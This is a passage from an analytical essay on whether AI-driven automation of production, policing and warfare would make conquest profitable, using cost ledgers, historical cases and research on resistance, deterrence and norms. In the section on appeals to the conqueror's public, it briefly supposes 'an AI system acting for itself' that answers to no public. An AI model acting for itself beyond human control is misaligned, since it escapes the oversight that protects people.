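Automated forces would also remove a political limit at home. Governments have abandoned occupations partly because voters or conscripts' families would not accept more deaths, and replacing soldiers with robots would avoid those deaths. But the force could also threaten the government that sent it. Julius Caesar used the legions that had conquered Gaul to seize power in Rome, and he had to win their loyalty first. A general who controlled an occupation force's software might not need soldiers' loyalty. Governments that fear this will want several people to approve the force's orders, which makes it slower and reintroduces people who can refuse.

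### Resisters with drones

Resisters can use the new technology too. Dafoe suggests AI could help citizens find others who share their views and act together. An AI adviser could also teach a small group how to avoid surveillance, repair a radio or plan supplies. Some capable models run on a home computer without an internet connection. Cheap drones have given irregular forces some of the capabilities of an air force.

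Hamas defeated an automated system on October 7, 2023. Israel had surrounded Gaza with a fence equipped with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the towers that carried the cameras, guns and communications equipment. Its fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had kept few troops nearby, partly because it trusted the fence. Hamas had been able to store weapons and train thousands of men in territory that Israel did not occupy at the time. Resisters under constant surveillance would find it much harder to make such preparations.

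Myanmar shows how quickly an advantage in drones can change hands. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups attacked its bases with commercial and homemade drones, with considerable success. The army then bought its own drones and jamming equipment, and by 2025 it was recapturing territory. A government can import equipment openly and in bulk, while resisters have to smuggle in their motors and batteries. An occupier can also shut down the mobile network, although its own machines may need it to communicate.

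Sabotage can succeed without defeating an occupier if it makes the occupation unprofitable, but destroying machines one at a time might not do enough damage. At the peak of the violence in Iraq in 2007, insurgents made about 1,500 attacks a week. If each had destroyed a robot worth $50,000, the losses would have come to $3.9 billion a year, or about $160 per Iraqi. That yearly total is less than the American troops cost per month in 2003. Insurgents could do far more damage by attacking power lines, pipelines and factories, which an occupier has to protect over long distances.

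Hacking could be worse for an occupier than bombs. A soldier who defects takes one rifle, but hackers who exploit a software flaw could disable every robot of the same type at once or turn them against the occupier. An occupier can limit this risk by using several independent systems, though this costs more. Resisters would probably need a rival power's help to find such flaws, as insurgents have often needed foreign weapons.

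On balance, the evidence suggests that an occupier has the advantage in places it already controls, because it can see who buys parts and who meets whom. Resisters have the better chance where they have a safe base or a foreign sponsor. AI therefore seems likely to reduce the cost of holding secure conquests more than that of holding insecure ones, and the savings will be greatest where nobody outside is willing to help the conquered.

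### The ledger with cheap policing

Suppose automated policing reduces the holding cost from 15 a year to 3, and everything else in the ledger stays the same.

| Line | Local workers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output under occupation | 70 a year | 100 a year |
| Keeping the workers or machines | −45 a year | −60 a year |
| Holding cost | −3 a year | −3 a year |
| **Surplus** | **22 a year** | **37 a year** |
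| Value today, at 5% | 440 | 740 |
| Cost of the war | −150 | −150 |
| Penalties from outsiders | −80 | −80 |
| **Net result of conquest** | **210** | **510** |

Saving 12 a year adds 240 to both results. With local workers, the old loss of 30 becomes a gain of 210.

In a rich country that produced $60,000 per person before the war, the original holding cost of 15 would be $9,000 per person, enough for 28 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants at what American soldiers cost in Iraq. A holding cost of 3 would be $1,800, enough for 5.6 soldiers per 1,000, about the density in Punjab, with nothing left for machines. If machines let the conqueror manage with 2.3 staff per 1,000, like the American police, the staff would cost about $740 per inhabitant and leave $1,060 for equipment. No occupier has managed with so few against serious resistance. If the holding cost fell only to 5, about the share of output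 that Xinjiang spent on security in 2017, the gain with local workers would be 170.

Cheap policing could matter more than automated production in an average country. If natural resources provide only 5% of output, machines cost 95 to produce 100, and holding the territory costs another 3, which leaves a surplus of 2. The conqueror would lose 190. Local workers produce less, but the conqueror pays them only 45 and keeps the rest. Automation might therefore first revive the older kind of conquest, in which the conqueror lives off other people's work.

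This would last only while people's work was worth more than it cost to support them, and machines that can police a city can probably do many of its other jobs too. It also assumes that closely watched people keep producing 70, although Brooks expected tighter supervision to make skilled people less inventive. But with a holding cost of 3, conquest would be unprofitable only if output fell below 59.5.

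## What happens to conquered people whose labor is not needed

Conquerors who need workers have to keep them alive, as Germany did in the Czech lands, and have to worry about strikes. Being needed has therefore protected conquered people and given them leverage. A conqueror whose machines did all the work would lose its main economic reason to feed the population and have much less to fear from a strike. The accounts so far include no cost for supporting people the conqueror no longer employed.

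### Why rulers need obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory of this leverage in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers get all their power from other people, who accept their authority, supply labor and skills, hand over goods and money, and punish anybody who disobeys. If enough of these people stop at once, the ruler's orders have no effect. In Sharp's account this is true even of armed rulers, because they need people to fire their weapons. He listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, boycotts and symbolic protests.

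The Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth describes a recent example from South Korea in *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (Krugman, 2025). When the president declared martial law one night in December 2024, trade unions called people to the parliament, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike. Chenoweth thinks this convinced the generals and others around the president that the attempt would fail. Parliament also put pressure on him by voting within hours to end martial law.

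Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth think this is partly because far more people will join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and because shooting unarmed people is more likely to backfire on a government. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances, although nonviolent methods did not make such defections significantly more likely.

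The record is less encouraging for people who live under foreign rule. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, reports only "a slight advantage" for nonviolent campaigns with territorial aims. None of the nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only four of the forty-one violent ones did. Resistance to a conqueror that annexes a country and stays for decades may be more like a secession campaign than a campaign against a temporary occupier.

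Other researchers doubt that nonviolent campaigns have a large advantage. A peaceful movement that fails early leaves few traces, so the data may omit many failures. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the main statistical result of Chenoweth and Stephan's book. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) concluded that the book misreported some results in ways that favored civil resistance, and that the data do not clearly support a substantial advantage. They stress that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. In April 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan issued an updated erratum and corrected tables.

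These criticisms do not affect Sharp's theory much, because it requires only that rulers suffer when people stop cooperating, not that peaceful campaigns do better than armed ones.

Both violent and nonviolent resistance have recently become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that less than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab now estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated, though its figure covers a narrower group of campaigns and more years. Governments may have learned how to divide movements, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied heavily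 on demonstrations and neglected general strikes. Strikes and boycotts often weaken a government more than huge demonstrations do, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), but people whose work nobody needed would have only demonstrations left.

### What survives when strikes stop working

Automation would remove several of the sources of leverage Sharp identified at once. If machines run the mines, a strike does not hurt the conqueror. Refusing to pay taxes achieves little if the conqueror gets its income directly from minerals and energy, and people without wages can do little damage by boycotting its goods. If machines also do the policing, there are fewer officers who might change sides.

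Conquered people whose labor is not needed could still obstruct the conqueror by sitting on a railway line or surrounding a power station. But that works only against a conqueror unwilling to hurt them, so their leverage depends mostly on whether foreign governments or the conqueror's own public can restrain it.

East Timor shows that outside help can matter. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 it had crushed most of the armed resistance in a campaign that caused the deaths of nearly a third of the population. The Timorese could not have harmed Indonesia much by striking, because Indonesia had more than 200 times as many people. From 1988, activists organized sit-ins at embassies and protests timed to the visits of foreign diplomats. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 peaceful protesters in Dili, the capital, and a British cameraman filmed the massacre. The broadcasts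 caused outrage abroad.

Independence still took another decade. An economic crisis and a popular uprising brought down Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, in 1998. East Timor was draining the Indonesian budget, and Suharto's successor, under strong foreign pressure, allowed a referendum there in 1999. Almost 80% of voters chose independence. Militias backed by Indonesia then devastated the territory until an Australian-led force arrived. So people with almost no economic leverage eventually freed themselves, but only after terrible losses and with the help of a crisis in the occupying country.

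The evidence on outside help is mixed. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, Stephan and Chenoweth found that those with open material support from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed, but international sanctions made no difference. Foreign states might also hesitate to confront a conqueror that had just shown how easily its machines could win a war.

Conquered people have also long appealed to the conqueror's own public. Chenoweth told Krugman that Gandhi's whole strategy depended on British newspaper readers finding attacks on peaceful Indians intolerable. Such appeals work only if the public sees what is happening, cares about it and can influence its government. The peace researcher Johan Galtung argued that resisters have less leverage when language, religion and culture separate them from their opponents. A conqueror that controls every camera and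 network in a territory could keep footage from getting out. A dictator whose security forces are machines, or an AI system acting for itself, might not have to answer to any public.

### Resource income and mass killing

Conquered people whose labor is not needed could face mass killing as well as neglect. Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site about peaceful protest, reports Chenoweth's finding that mass killings occurred in 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. Governments may spare peaceful opponents out of conscience or fear of scandal, but also because they need them as workers and taxpayers.

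*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models this economic motive mathematically. In the model, one of two groups in a country holds power, and the country gets income from natural resources and from people's work. Killing members of the other group leaves fewer people to claim a share of the resource income or fight for it later, but the group in power also loses whatever it gained from their work.

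Suppose a country's resources earn 100 a year and the group in power makes up 60% of the population. If everyone gets an equal share, this group receives 60 and the others receive 40. If the group also gains 50 a year from the others' work, for example through taxes, it is better off with them alive. If automation reduced that gain to 10, the group would be 30 a year worse off than if the others were gone. The example ignores the cost of killing them and any moral objection to it.

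Esteban and colleagues' model predicts that mass killings are most likely where resource income is large, labor productivity is low, society is polarized, and institutions constrain how the group in power shares the income. They tested this with data on countries and individual ethnic groups, and the results confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds and of the other main factors.

In a conquered country with automated production, as in the dangerous case, most of the income worth taking would come from resources, and people's work would add little to it. The prediction about institutions also suggests that rules meant to protect the conquered could put them at risk. A conqueror that must pay a fixed amount for each survivor saves money when fewer people survive. A fixed total payment, divided among the survivors, would not create this incentive.

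But the comparison is far from exact. Low labor productivity usually goes with poverty, weak government and civil war, whereas a conqueror with advanced AI would be rich and well organized. In the model, part of the motive for killing is to weaken a group that might fight later. A conqueror with cheap and reliable automated policing would have less fear of rebellion, and so less reason to kill potential rebels.

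### Settler frontiers

The European settlers of North America and Australia mostly wanted land and brought their own workers, so they are the closest historical parallel to a conqueror with machines. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe argued that this explains much of how they treated the people they found. Colonizers who live off local labor have to preserve the population, while settlers want to replace it. Wolfe wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event" because removal continued long after the fighting, as governments confined people to reservations, broke up their shared land and took children from their families.

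Wolfe found a clear sign of this in American racial rules. The United States came to count anyone with a known African ancestor as black, which suited slaveholders, because each enslaved child added to their wealth. It defined Native Americans much more narrowly, often by how many of their ancestors were Native. Over time this reduced the number of people who could claim land.

Removal could be expensive. Congress set aside $500,000 in 1830 to move Native nations west of the Mississippi. The Second Seminole War, fought in Florida from 1835 to 1842, cost an estimated $30 million to $40 million, and about 1,500 American soldiers died. The United States removed around 4,000 people during the war, at a cost of at least $7,500 per person, or about 25 years' pay for a laborer who earned a dollar a day.

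The land was worth much more in total. In 1836 alone, the federal government sold almost $25 million of public land, all of which had once belonged to Native nations. It collected less than that from customs duties. Over the following century, the same land supported much of what became the world's largest economy. So the settlers and their descendants almost certainly profited from conquest, even though parts of it, like the Florida war, probably lost money.

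Removing Native Americans from their land paid partly because the people who gained did not bear most of the cost. Georgia gave away Cherokee land to white citizens in a lottery in 1832, and in 1838 federal soldiers began driving out the owners. About 4,000 of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees died. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue more broadly in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that early settlers often bought land from Native Americans because they would otherwise have had to fight for it themselves. When a standing army took over the fighting at other taxpayers' expense, battles became more common and bargaining declined. An army of cheap robots might likewise make a conqueror more willing to fight and less willing to bargain.

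Settlers treated Native people better where they needed them. For two centuries the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs in Canada from Indigenous hunters, whom it could not easily replace, and mostly stayed at peace with them. Pressure on Indigenous land grew when farmers arrived.

Britain took Aboriginal land in Australia without treaties, but even this conquest required some collaboration. In Queensland, the Native Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers, did much of the killing on the frontier. The troopers usually came from distant districts. Conquerors who could use machines instead would not need such recruits.

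On cattle stations in northern Australia, Aboriginal labor was valuable at first but later lost its value. The stations relied on Aboriginal stockmen, who worked for low pay or rations and often lived with their families on what had been their own land. In 1966 about 200 Gurindji workers and relatives walked off the Wave Hill station, and in 1975 the government returned part of their land. An arbitration commission also ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should get equal wages from the end of 1968. Many owners responded by dismissing them and herding cattle with helicopters and trucks. Families had to leave the stations for camps near towns. By then they were citizens who could vote and claim welfare payments, so they still had food even though they had lost their homes and livelihoods.

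An automated conquest would differ from these frontiers in at least two ways. Disease caused most of the population collapse in both places and made the land much easier to take, but machines would bring no such epidemic, and a modern country may have tens of millions of people. Settlers also wanted the same fertile, well-watered land that the inhabitants were using. Solar panels and mines can go in deserts where few people live, so a conqueror could leave most towns alone until usable land and energy became scarce. The similarity would be greatest then, because machines and people would be competing for the same land.

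### The intelligence curse

A similar argument applies to governments and their own citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) named it after the resource curse, the idea that countries with oil or diamonds often serve their people badly because the government does not need them to be productive. Other governments depend on taxes from healthy, educated workers, so they have a reason to pay for schools and hospitals. If AI and the machines it runs produced nearly all the wealth, governments would lose this reason even in countries with no oil.

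*The Intelligence Curse* argues that good institutions alone would not be a stable solution, because the people who maintain them would be losing power. It therefore proposes spreading decentralized technology that keeps ordinary people economically relevant. This could help as long as people can still add economic value. If machines could eventually do every job for less, as in Restrepo's model, people would need to own the machines or the land to keep any economic power.

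Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian. Michael Ross argues that oil has hindered democracy since the 1970s, when governments took over the oil income that had gone to foreign companies. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has saved much of the income for its citizens.

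Pensions are also evidence against a simple version of the argument. Rich democracies spend an average of about 8% of their output on public pensions for people who have mostly stopped working. Retired people vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. Citizens who keep the vote might therefore do well even if their labor is not needed.

Conquered people would have none of these protections unless the conqueror granted them. They would have no vote, few relatives among the conquerors and no institutions older than the conqueror's new wealth. The intelligence curse could also harm them indirectly by weakening the conqueror's own citizens, the public to which people like Gandhi appealed.

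### The ledger with people to support

Suppose the conqueror replaces the workers with machines but spends the equivalent of 20 percent of the country's prewar annual output each year to support the population. If the country produced $60,000 per person a year before the war, this support comes to $12,000 per person a year.

| Line | Old holding cost | With automated policing |
|---|---|---|
| Output under occupation | 100 a year | 100 a year |
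| Keeping the machines | −60 a year | −60 a year |
| Holding cost | −15 a year | −3 a year |
| Supporting the population | −20 a year | −20 a year |
| **Surplus** | **5 a year** | **17 a year** |
| Value today, at 5% | 100 | 340 |
| Cost of the war | −150 | −150 |
| Penalties from outsiders | −80 | −80 |
| **Net result of conquest** | **−130** | **110** |

Supporting the population reduces both results by 400. At the old holding cost, a gain of 270 becomes a loss of 130. With automated policing, the gain falls from 510 to 110. These figures assume unusually rich natural resources, which provide 40 of the 100 units of output. In a country where resources provided only 5, the income would cover less than half the cost of support.

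A conqueror that had to support people anyway would do better to employ them. Conquest gained 210 with automated policing and local workers, compared with 110 here. Workers cost 45 a year, which is 25 more than supporting them idle, and produce 70, so employing them adds 45. Machines cost 60 and produce 100, so they add 40. An obligation to support the population could therefore preserve some jobs that machines would otherwise take.

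But a conqueror that could abandon the people would gain 510, so it would need a strong reason to keep supporting them. It might fear revolt, since hungry people with nothing to lose may fight harder. Feeding them to prevent revolt would be worthwhile only if leaving them hungry added at least 20 a year in policing and damage. With automated policing, the conqueror's holding cost would have to rise from 3 to 23, well above what it paid before automation. Cheap policing thus makes support easier to afford but reduces the conqueror's need to buy peace.

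Foreign governments could threaten further penalties. To outweigh the saving, these would have to cost the conqueror another 400 at once, or 20 every year, which is a fifth of the conquered country's prewar output. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 already requires an occupier to ensure that people have food and medicine as far as its means allow. But other governments would have to enforce the convention, and outsiders may end up paying for the supplies themselves, as the American-led relief commission did in Belgium during the First World War.

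Moral concern could be enough to make a conqueror support people whose labor it doesn't need, if support cost little relative to its wealth. A power with an income of 1,000 a year would spend 2% of it on support costing 20 a year. If its income grew tenfold and the cost of support stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.2%. Mere survival costs much less than 20. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, or about 1.8 a year in the ledger. Even a conqueror that cared very little might pay that much, so people could survive an automated conquest and still lose nearly everything they had. A population that expected this would have more reason to fight than one that expected only to pay taxes to a new ruler.

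Survivors would also depend on the conqueror's goodwill. After hunters destroyed most of the bison on the American Great Plains, the United States gave food to the Lakota, who could no longer feed themselves. In 1876, after prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, Congress refused to pay for more rations unless the Lakota gave up the hills, which an 1868 treaty had guaranteed them. The government took the land the next year. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Lakota compensation, but the Lakota have refused the money and still ask for the land.

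## Costs of conquest that automation does not remove

In the ledger, a territory is worth 740 to a conqueror that has automated both production and policing and abandons the population. The war and the penalties from outsiders cost 230, leaving a gain of 510. To deter the conqueror, these two costs would have to exceed 740, compared with 200 before automation. That threshold would be much lower for a country without unusually rich resources.

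Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that the costs can grow this large. Ukraine produced about $200 billion in 2021, so one unit in the ledger would be $2 billion, and 740 units would be about $1.5 trillion. In February 2024 a senior US defense official estimated that Russia had spent up to $211 billion on the war and would lose $1.3 trillion in economic growth by 2026, which together come to about 755 units. The estimate of lost growth may be too high, since Russia's economy grew faster in 2024 than most forecasters expected, but the fighting has also continued long after the estimate was made. The cost of a war depends heavily on how long the defender can hold out, and this one would have cost Russia far less if Kyiv had fallen within days.

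### Cheaper and less decisive wars

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) predicts that military machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. In his account, governments usually prefer a settlement to a war, and they fight mainly when they disagree about who would win or who cares more about the outcome. Fighting helps settle the disagreement because both sides learn which army is stronger, and a government that keeps accepting casualties shows that it cares.

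Governments that can send machines to fight instead of soldiers will use force more often, including over places they once thought were not worth soldiers' lives. But a government that risks only machines proves little about its resolve. Its opponent can lose every robot, refuse to give in and build more. Both sides will then look for something the other can't bear to lose, and Gartzke fears that they will attack civilians.

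Some evidence suggests that states fight more often when fighting is less burdensome. The United States has used drones in Pakistan and Yemen with little debate at home. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. But most were civil wars with many causes, so the count does not show that drones are responsible.

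Whether wars become less decisive depends on what the attacker wants. Gartzke distinguishes conquest from coercion with the example of a mugging. A mugger who demands a wallet needs the victim to hand it over, while one who knocks the victim out can just take it. In 1991, weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, but ground troops drove his army out in about four days. The loser still decides whether to give in if machines can only destroy things, but not if they can take and hold ground. Gartzke thinks cheap ground robots could revive occupation, because the labor it required helped to end colonialism. His prediction that wars will become less decisive therefore fits limited wars better than conquest.

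A conqueror could still have to fight repeatedly if the loser's allies or exiled government rearmed. If machines cut the cost of a war from 150 to 50 but the conqueror had to fight again every five years, the present value of the wars' costs would be 231 at an interest rate of 5%. That is more than the cost of one decisive war, but the conqueror would still gain 429.

The predicted attacks on civilians have a precedent in the Second World War. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers partly to avoid repeating the trench slaughter of the First World War, but the crews could rarely hit military targets, so they bombed whole cities. Armies also attack civilians when there are plenty of enemy soldiers to fight, as Russia has done by bombarding Ukrainian cities and power stations.

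People whose country has fallen to robots might attack the conqueror's population at home, a cost that the ledger leaves out. Gartzke points out that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid got American troops out of Mogadishu by killing 18 of them. However, the United States was earning nothing in Somalia, and a conqueror that collected 37 a year from a territory would have more reason to stay.

### Attack, defense and destruction

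The cost of the war also depends on whether new weapons help attackers or defenders more. Dafoe calls a technology defense-biased if, for a given goal, attacking costs relatively more than defending, and offense-biased if attacking costs relatively less. A destruction-biased technology makes it easy to destroy value but perhaps hard to capture it.

Suppose outsiders' penalties stay at 80, so the war must cost the attacker more than 660 to deter it. If the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to win, the defender needs forces worth 220, or a little over two years of its output. If the attacker only has to match the defender's spending, the defender needs 660. If the attacker can win by spending half as much, the defender needs 1,320, which is more than thirteen years of output. Dafoe expects defense-biased technology to make a world of several powers more stable. One likely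 reason, given these figures, is that it lets a country protect itself without being as rich as its neighbor.

Weapons that are better at destroying than seizing, such as long-range missiles, discourage conquest for profit because a defender can use them to punish an invader and destroy what it came to take. They are more useful to a power that only wants to cripple a rival.

The political scientist James Fearon guesses, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that advanced AI will favor defenders in conventional war. He argues that AI should improve surveillance and targeting for both sides, but attackers have to cross open ground, where they are easier to see and hit. Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports his guess so far. In 2024, with drones watching most of the front, Russia captured about 4,200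 square kilometers, or 0.7% of Ukraine. By Ukraine's count, more than 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded that year.

When only the attacker has the new weapons, it can do much better. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, whose Armenian defenders had few ways to counter them.

### Robots that hold ground

Both armies in Ukraine first used ground robots, mostly simple flatbed trolleys on tracks, to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Another Ukrainian unit reported that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, returning regularly for ammunition and maintenance.

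*These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) reports that the use of robots to hold and retake positions grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, five Russian soldiers slipped behind the front line and hid in buildings. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns, without sending infantry. In July, Ukraine landed an armed robot on the Russian-occupied Kinburn Spit, though the outcome was unclear. Ukraine now has several thousand ground robots.

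People still steer these machines, mostly through the Starlink satellite network. Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an advantage. Russia is working with China on ways to jam the service. Self-driving robots would not need the connection, but they still struggle to cross ground churned up by shelling. The Ukrainian army has ruled out humanoid robots for now because they are heavy and expensive and often fall over.

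This is good evidence that a machine can do an infantryman's job in a trench for days or weeks, but weaker evidence about conquest. A robot that holds a trench can shoot anybody who approaches, but an occupier in a town has to let most people pass. Ukraine has used most of its robots to defend its own territory, which has made Russia's conquest harder. If a private company can switch off an army's robots, outsiders may have a new way to stop an invasion.

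### Nuclear retaliation

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even after losing every battle. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe, but now it can deter an invasion by itself.

Suppose the conqueror produces 1,000 a year and the country it wants has 20 nuclear warheads. Each warhead that gets through destroys one of the conqueror's cities and costs it 3,000, or three years of output. The conqueror tries to destroy the warheads before launch and shoot down any that are launched. Its expected loss is the number of warheads, times the chance that each gets through, times 3,000.

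| Share of warheads stopped | Expected loss from 20 warheads | Expected loss from 40 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 99% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 99.5% | 300 | 600 |

Conquest would earn 510 if no warheads got through, but a conqueror that stops 99% of 20 warheads should still expect a net loss. At 99.5% it can expect a net gain of 210, though another 20 warheads would erase that gain. The conqueror also cannot measure its interception rate in advance. If it believed the rate was 99.5% but the true rate was 97%, it would expect the warheads to cost it 300 when the actual expected cost was 1,800. Most leaders would probably be more cautious than these figures suggest, since they might die in one of the cities hit.

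The current debate is about whether AI could make a disarming first strike likely enough to succeed. Fearon thinks it could not, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once and nobody can rehearse them against a real enemy. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work he draws on, argues that combining data from the many sensors involved may be impossible for any computer, particularly if the defender uses decoys. A country that feared better missile defenses could also deliver its bombs another way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that smugglers could hide small bombs in an enemy's cities in advance.

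Pruet, Makanju and colleagues are less sure that submarines will stay hidden (*AI and International Security*, OpenAI, 2026). They imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, which would give navies a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines whose value as a deterrent depends on staying hidden, and detection technology could be decades ahead of what their designers planned for. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. The same research could produce quieter submarines and better decoys. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that submarines could move to large lakes, such as Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

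Fearon's case is stronger when the defender has a large arsenal. With 1,500 warheads, even a 99.9% success rate would leave an expected loss of 4,500. Small arsenals offer much less margin, especially if the defender keeps its warheads in a few places that an enemy can watch. Other contributors to Kreps and colleagues add that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, true or not, and that a government that expects to lose its deterrent might start a preventive war.

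Nuclear weapons also protect a country's heartland better than its edges. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can win even if its army is weaker. People defending their capital will usually accept more risk than an invader that came for minerals. But few governments would risk their cities for a remote island. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain retook them with conventional forces.

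### Coalitions and sanctions

Other countries can make conquest less profitable by fighting the conqueror, refusing to trade with it or arming its victim. They have a motive to do so because a power that conquers one neighbor becomes more dangerous to the rest. European states formed one coalition after another until they defeated Napoleon.

Coalitions often fail because each member would rather let the others pay. Suppose stopping a conquest is worth 30 to each of ten countries and costs 100 in total. Together they would gain 200, but any country that acted alone would lose 70, and each can hope the other nine will stop the conquest without its help. In 2007, William Wohlforth and other scholars reported that, across eight international systems spanning more than two thousand years, balancing against a rising power failed about as often as it succeeded. In ancient China, the state of Qin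 conquered its last six rivals within a decade, partly because they did not stay united against it.

Automation could help coalitions as well as conquerors. If Gartzke is right that governments fight more readily when they risk only machines, countries that would not send soldiers to defend a distant victim might send robots. They could also send the robots much faster than they could train an army.

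Sanctions cost outsiders less than a war does, but they may not be severe enough to cancel the conqueror's gain. If the war of conquest costs 150, sanctions and other penalties have to cost the conqueror at least 590 to do that. How severe a loss of 590 is depends on the size of the conqueror's economy.

| Conqueror's own output | Yearly loss needed if sanctions are permanent | Yearly loss needed if they last ten years |
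|---|---|---|
| 100 a year, the same as its victim | 30% of output | 76% of output |
| 1,000 a year | 3% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 a year | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A large economy has more to lose from sanctions, so even mild ones can outweigh the value of a small country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, one and a half times Ukraine's yearly output before the war, or 150 in the ledger. But a large economy is also harder to isolate, and Russia sold much of the oil that Europe would no longer buy to India and China. Sanctions also deter an invasion only if the conqueror expects them, and governments often expect outsiders to lose interest within a few years.

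### The norm against conquest

Outsiders are more likely to penalize conquest if they agree that it is wrong, and for centuries they did not. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro explain that conquest used to give the winner legal ownership. Countries outside the war had a duty to treat both sides equally, so sanctioning only the aggressor could be illegal. They date the change to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which most states renounced war as a way of settling disputes. By their count, the average state's chance of suffering a conquest in any given year fell from about 1.3% between 1816 and 1928 to 0.17% after 1948.

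Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) also found that states had become much less likely to change borders by force. About 80% of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with 30% afterward. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal credits the territorial integrity norm for this sudden drop. She points out that the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left both countries' borders alone.

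*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) disputes that a norm against taking land explains the decline of conquest. Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but Altman's data show that attempts to take small pieces of territory remained common. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small area and hope to avoid war, a tactic known as a fait accompli. They tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. A norm against taking land should have reduced these small seizures too. Altman concludes that states are mainly avoiding war, and that conquest declined because war became less common.

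The disagreement matters for automated conquest because a norm against taking land could survive cheaper wars, but a fear of war might not survive machines that make war less frightening. Automation could also raise the value of the kind of place that states already seize, such as an empty desert that suits solar panels. So far, though, profit has seldom been the motive. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) finds that the value of the land largely fails to explain seizures since 1945. States more often took territory to be seen taking it, and some attempts began with officers who wanted to advance their careers.

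Even a successful conqueror may have trouble getting others to accept its gains. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, notes that other states often do not recognize the results of wars as legal. The exiled owners might then sue a mining company that bought ore from the territory, so the conqueror would have to sell the ore at a discount.

The norm against conquest has lost some of its support since 2022. When Russia invaded Ukraine that year, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion. In February 2025, only 93 voted for a resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. A month earlier, Donald Trump had refused to rule out force to take Greenland and the Panama Canal, although in January 2026 he said he would not use it against Greenland. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back*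 (2025) describes the norm as "now crumbling" and warns that other powers may be tempted to seize land if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, particularly if other countries recognize its claim. The war was still going on in August 2026.

But states have not gone back to conquering whole countries. *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's introduction to Altman's new book, describes data on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests declined over that period, while small seizures continued. No state has ever permanently absorbed an entire UN member by force. The norm against conquest is clearly weaker among governments than it was in 2022, but it is too early to tell whether this has made large conquests more likely.

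### If conquest paid the outsiders too

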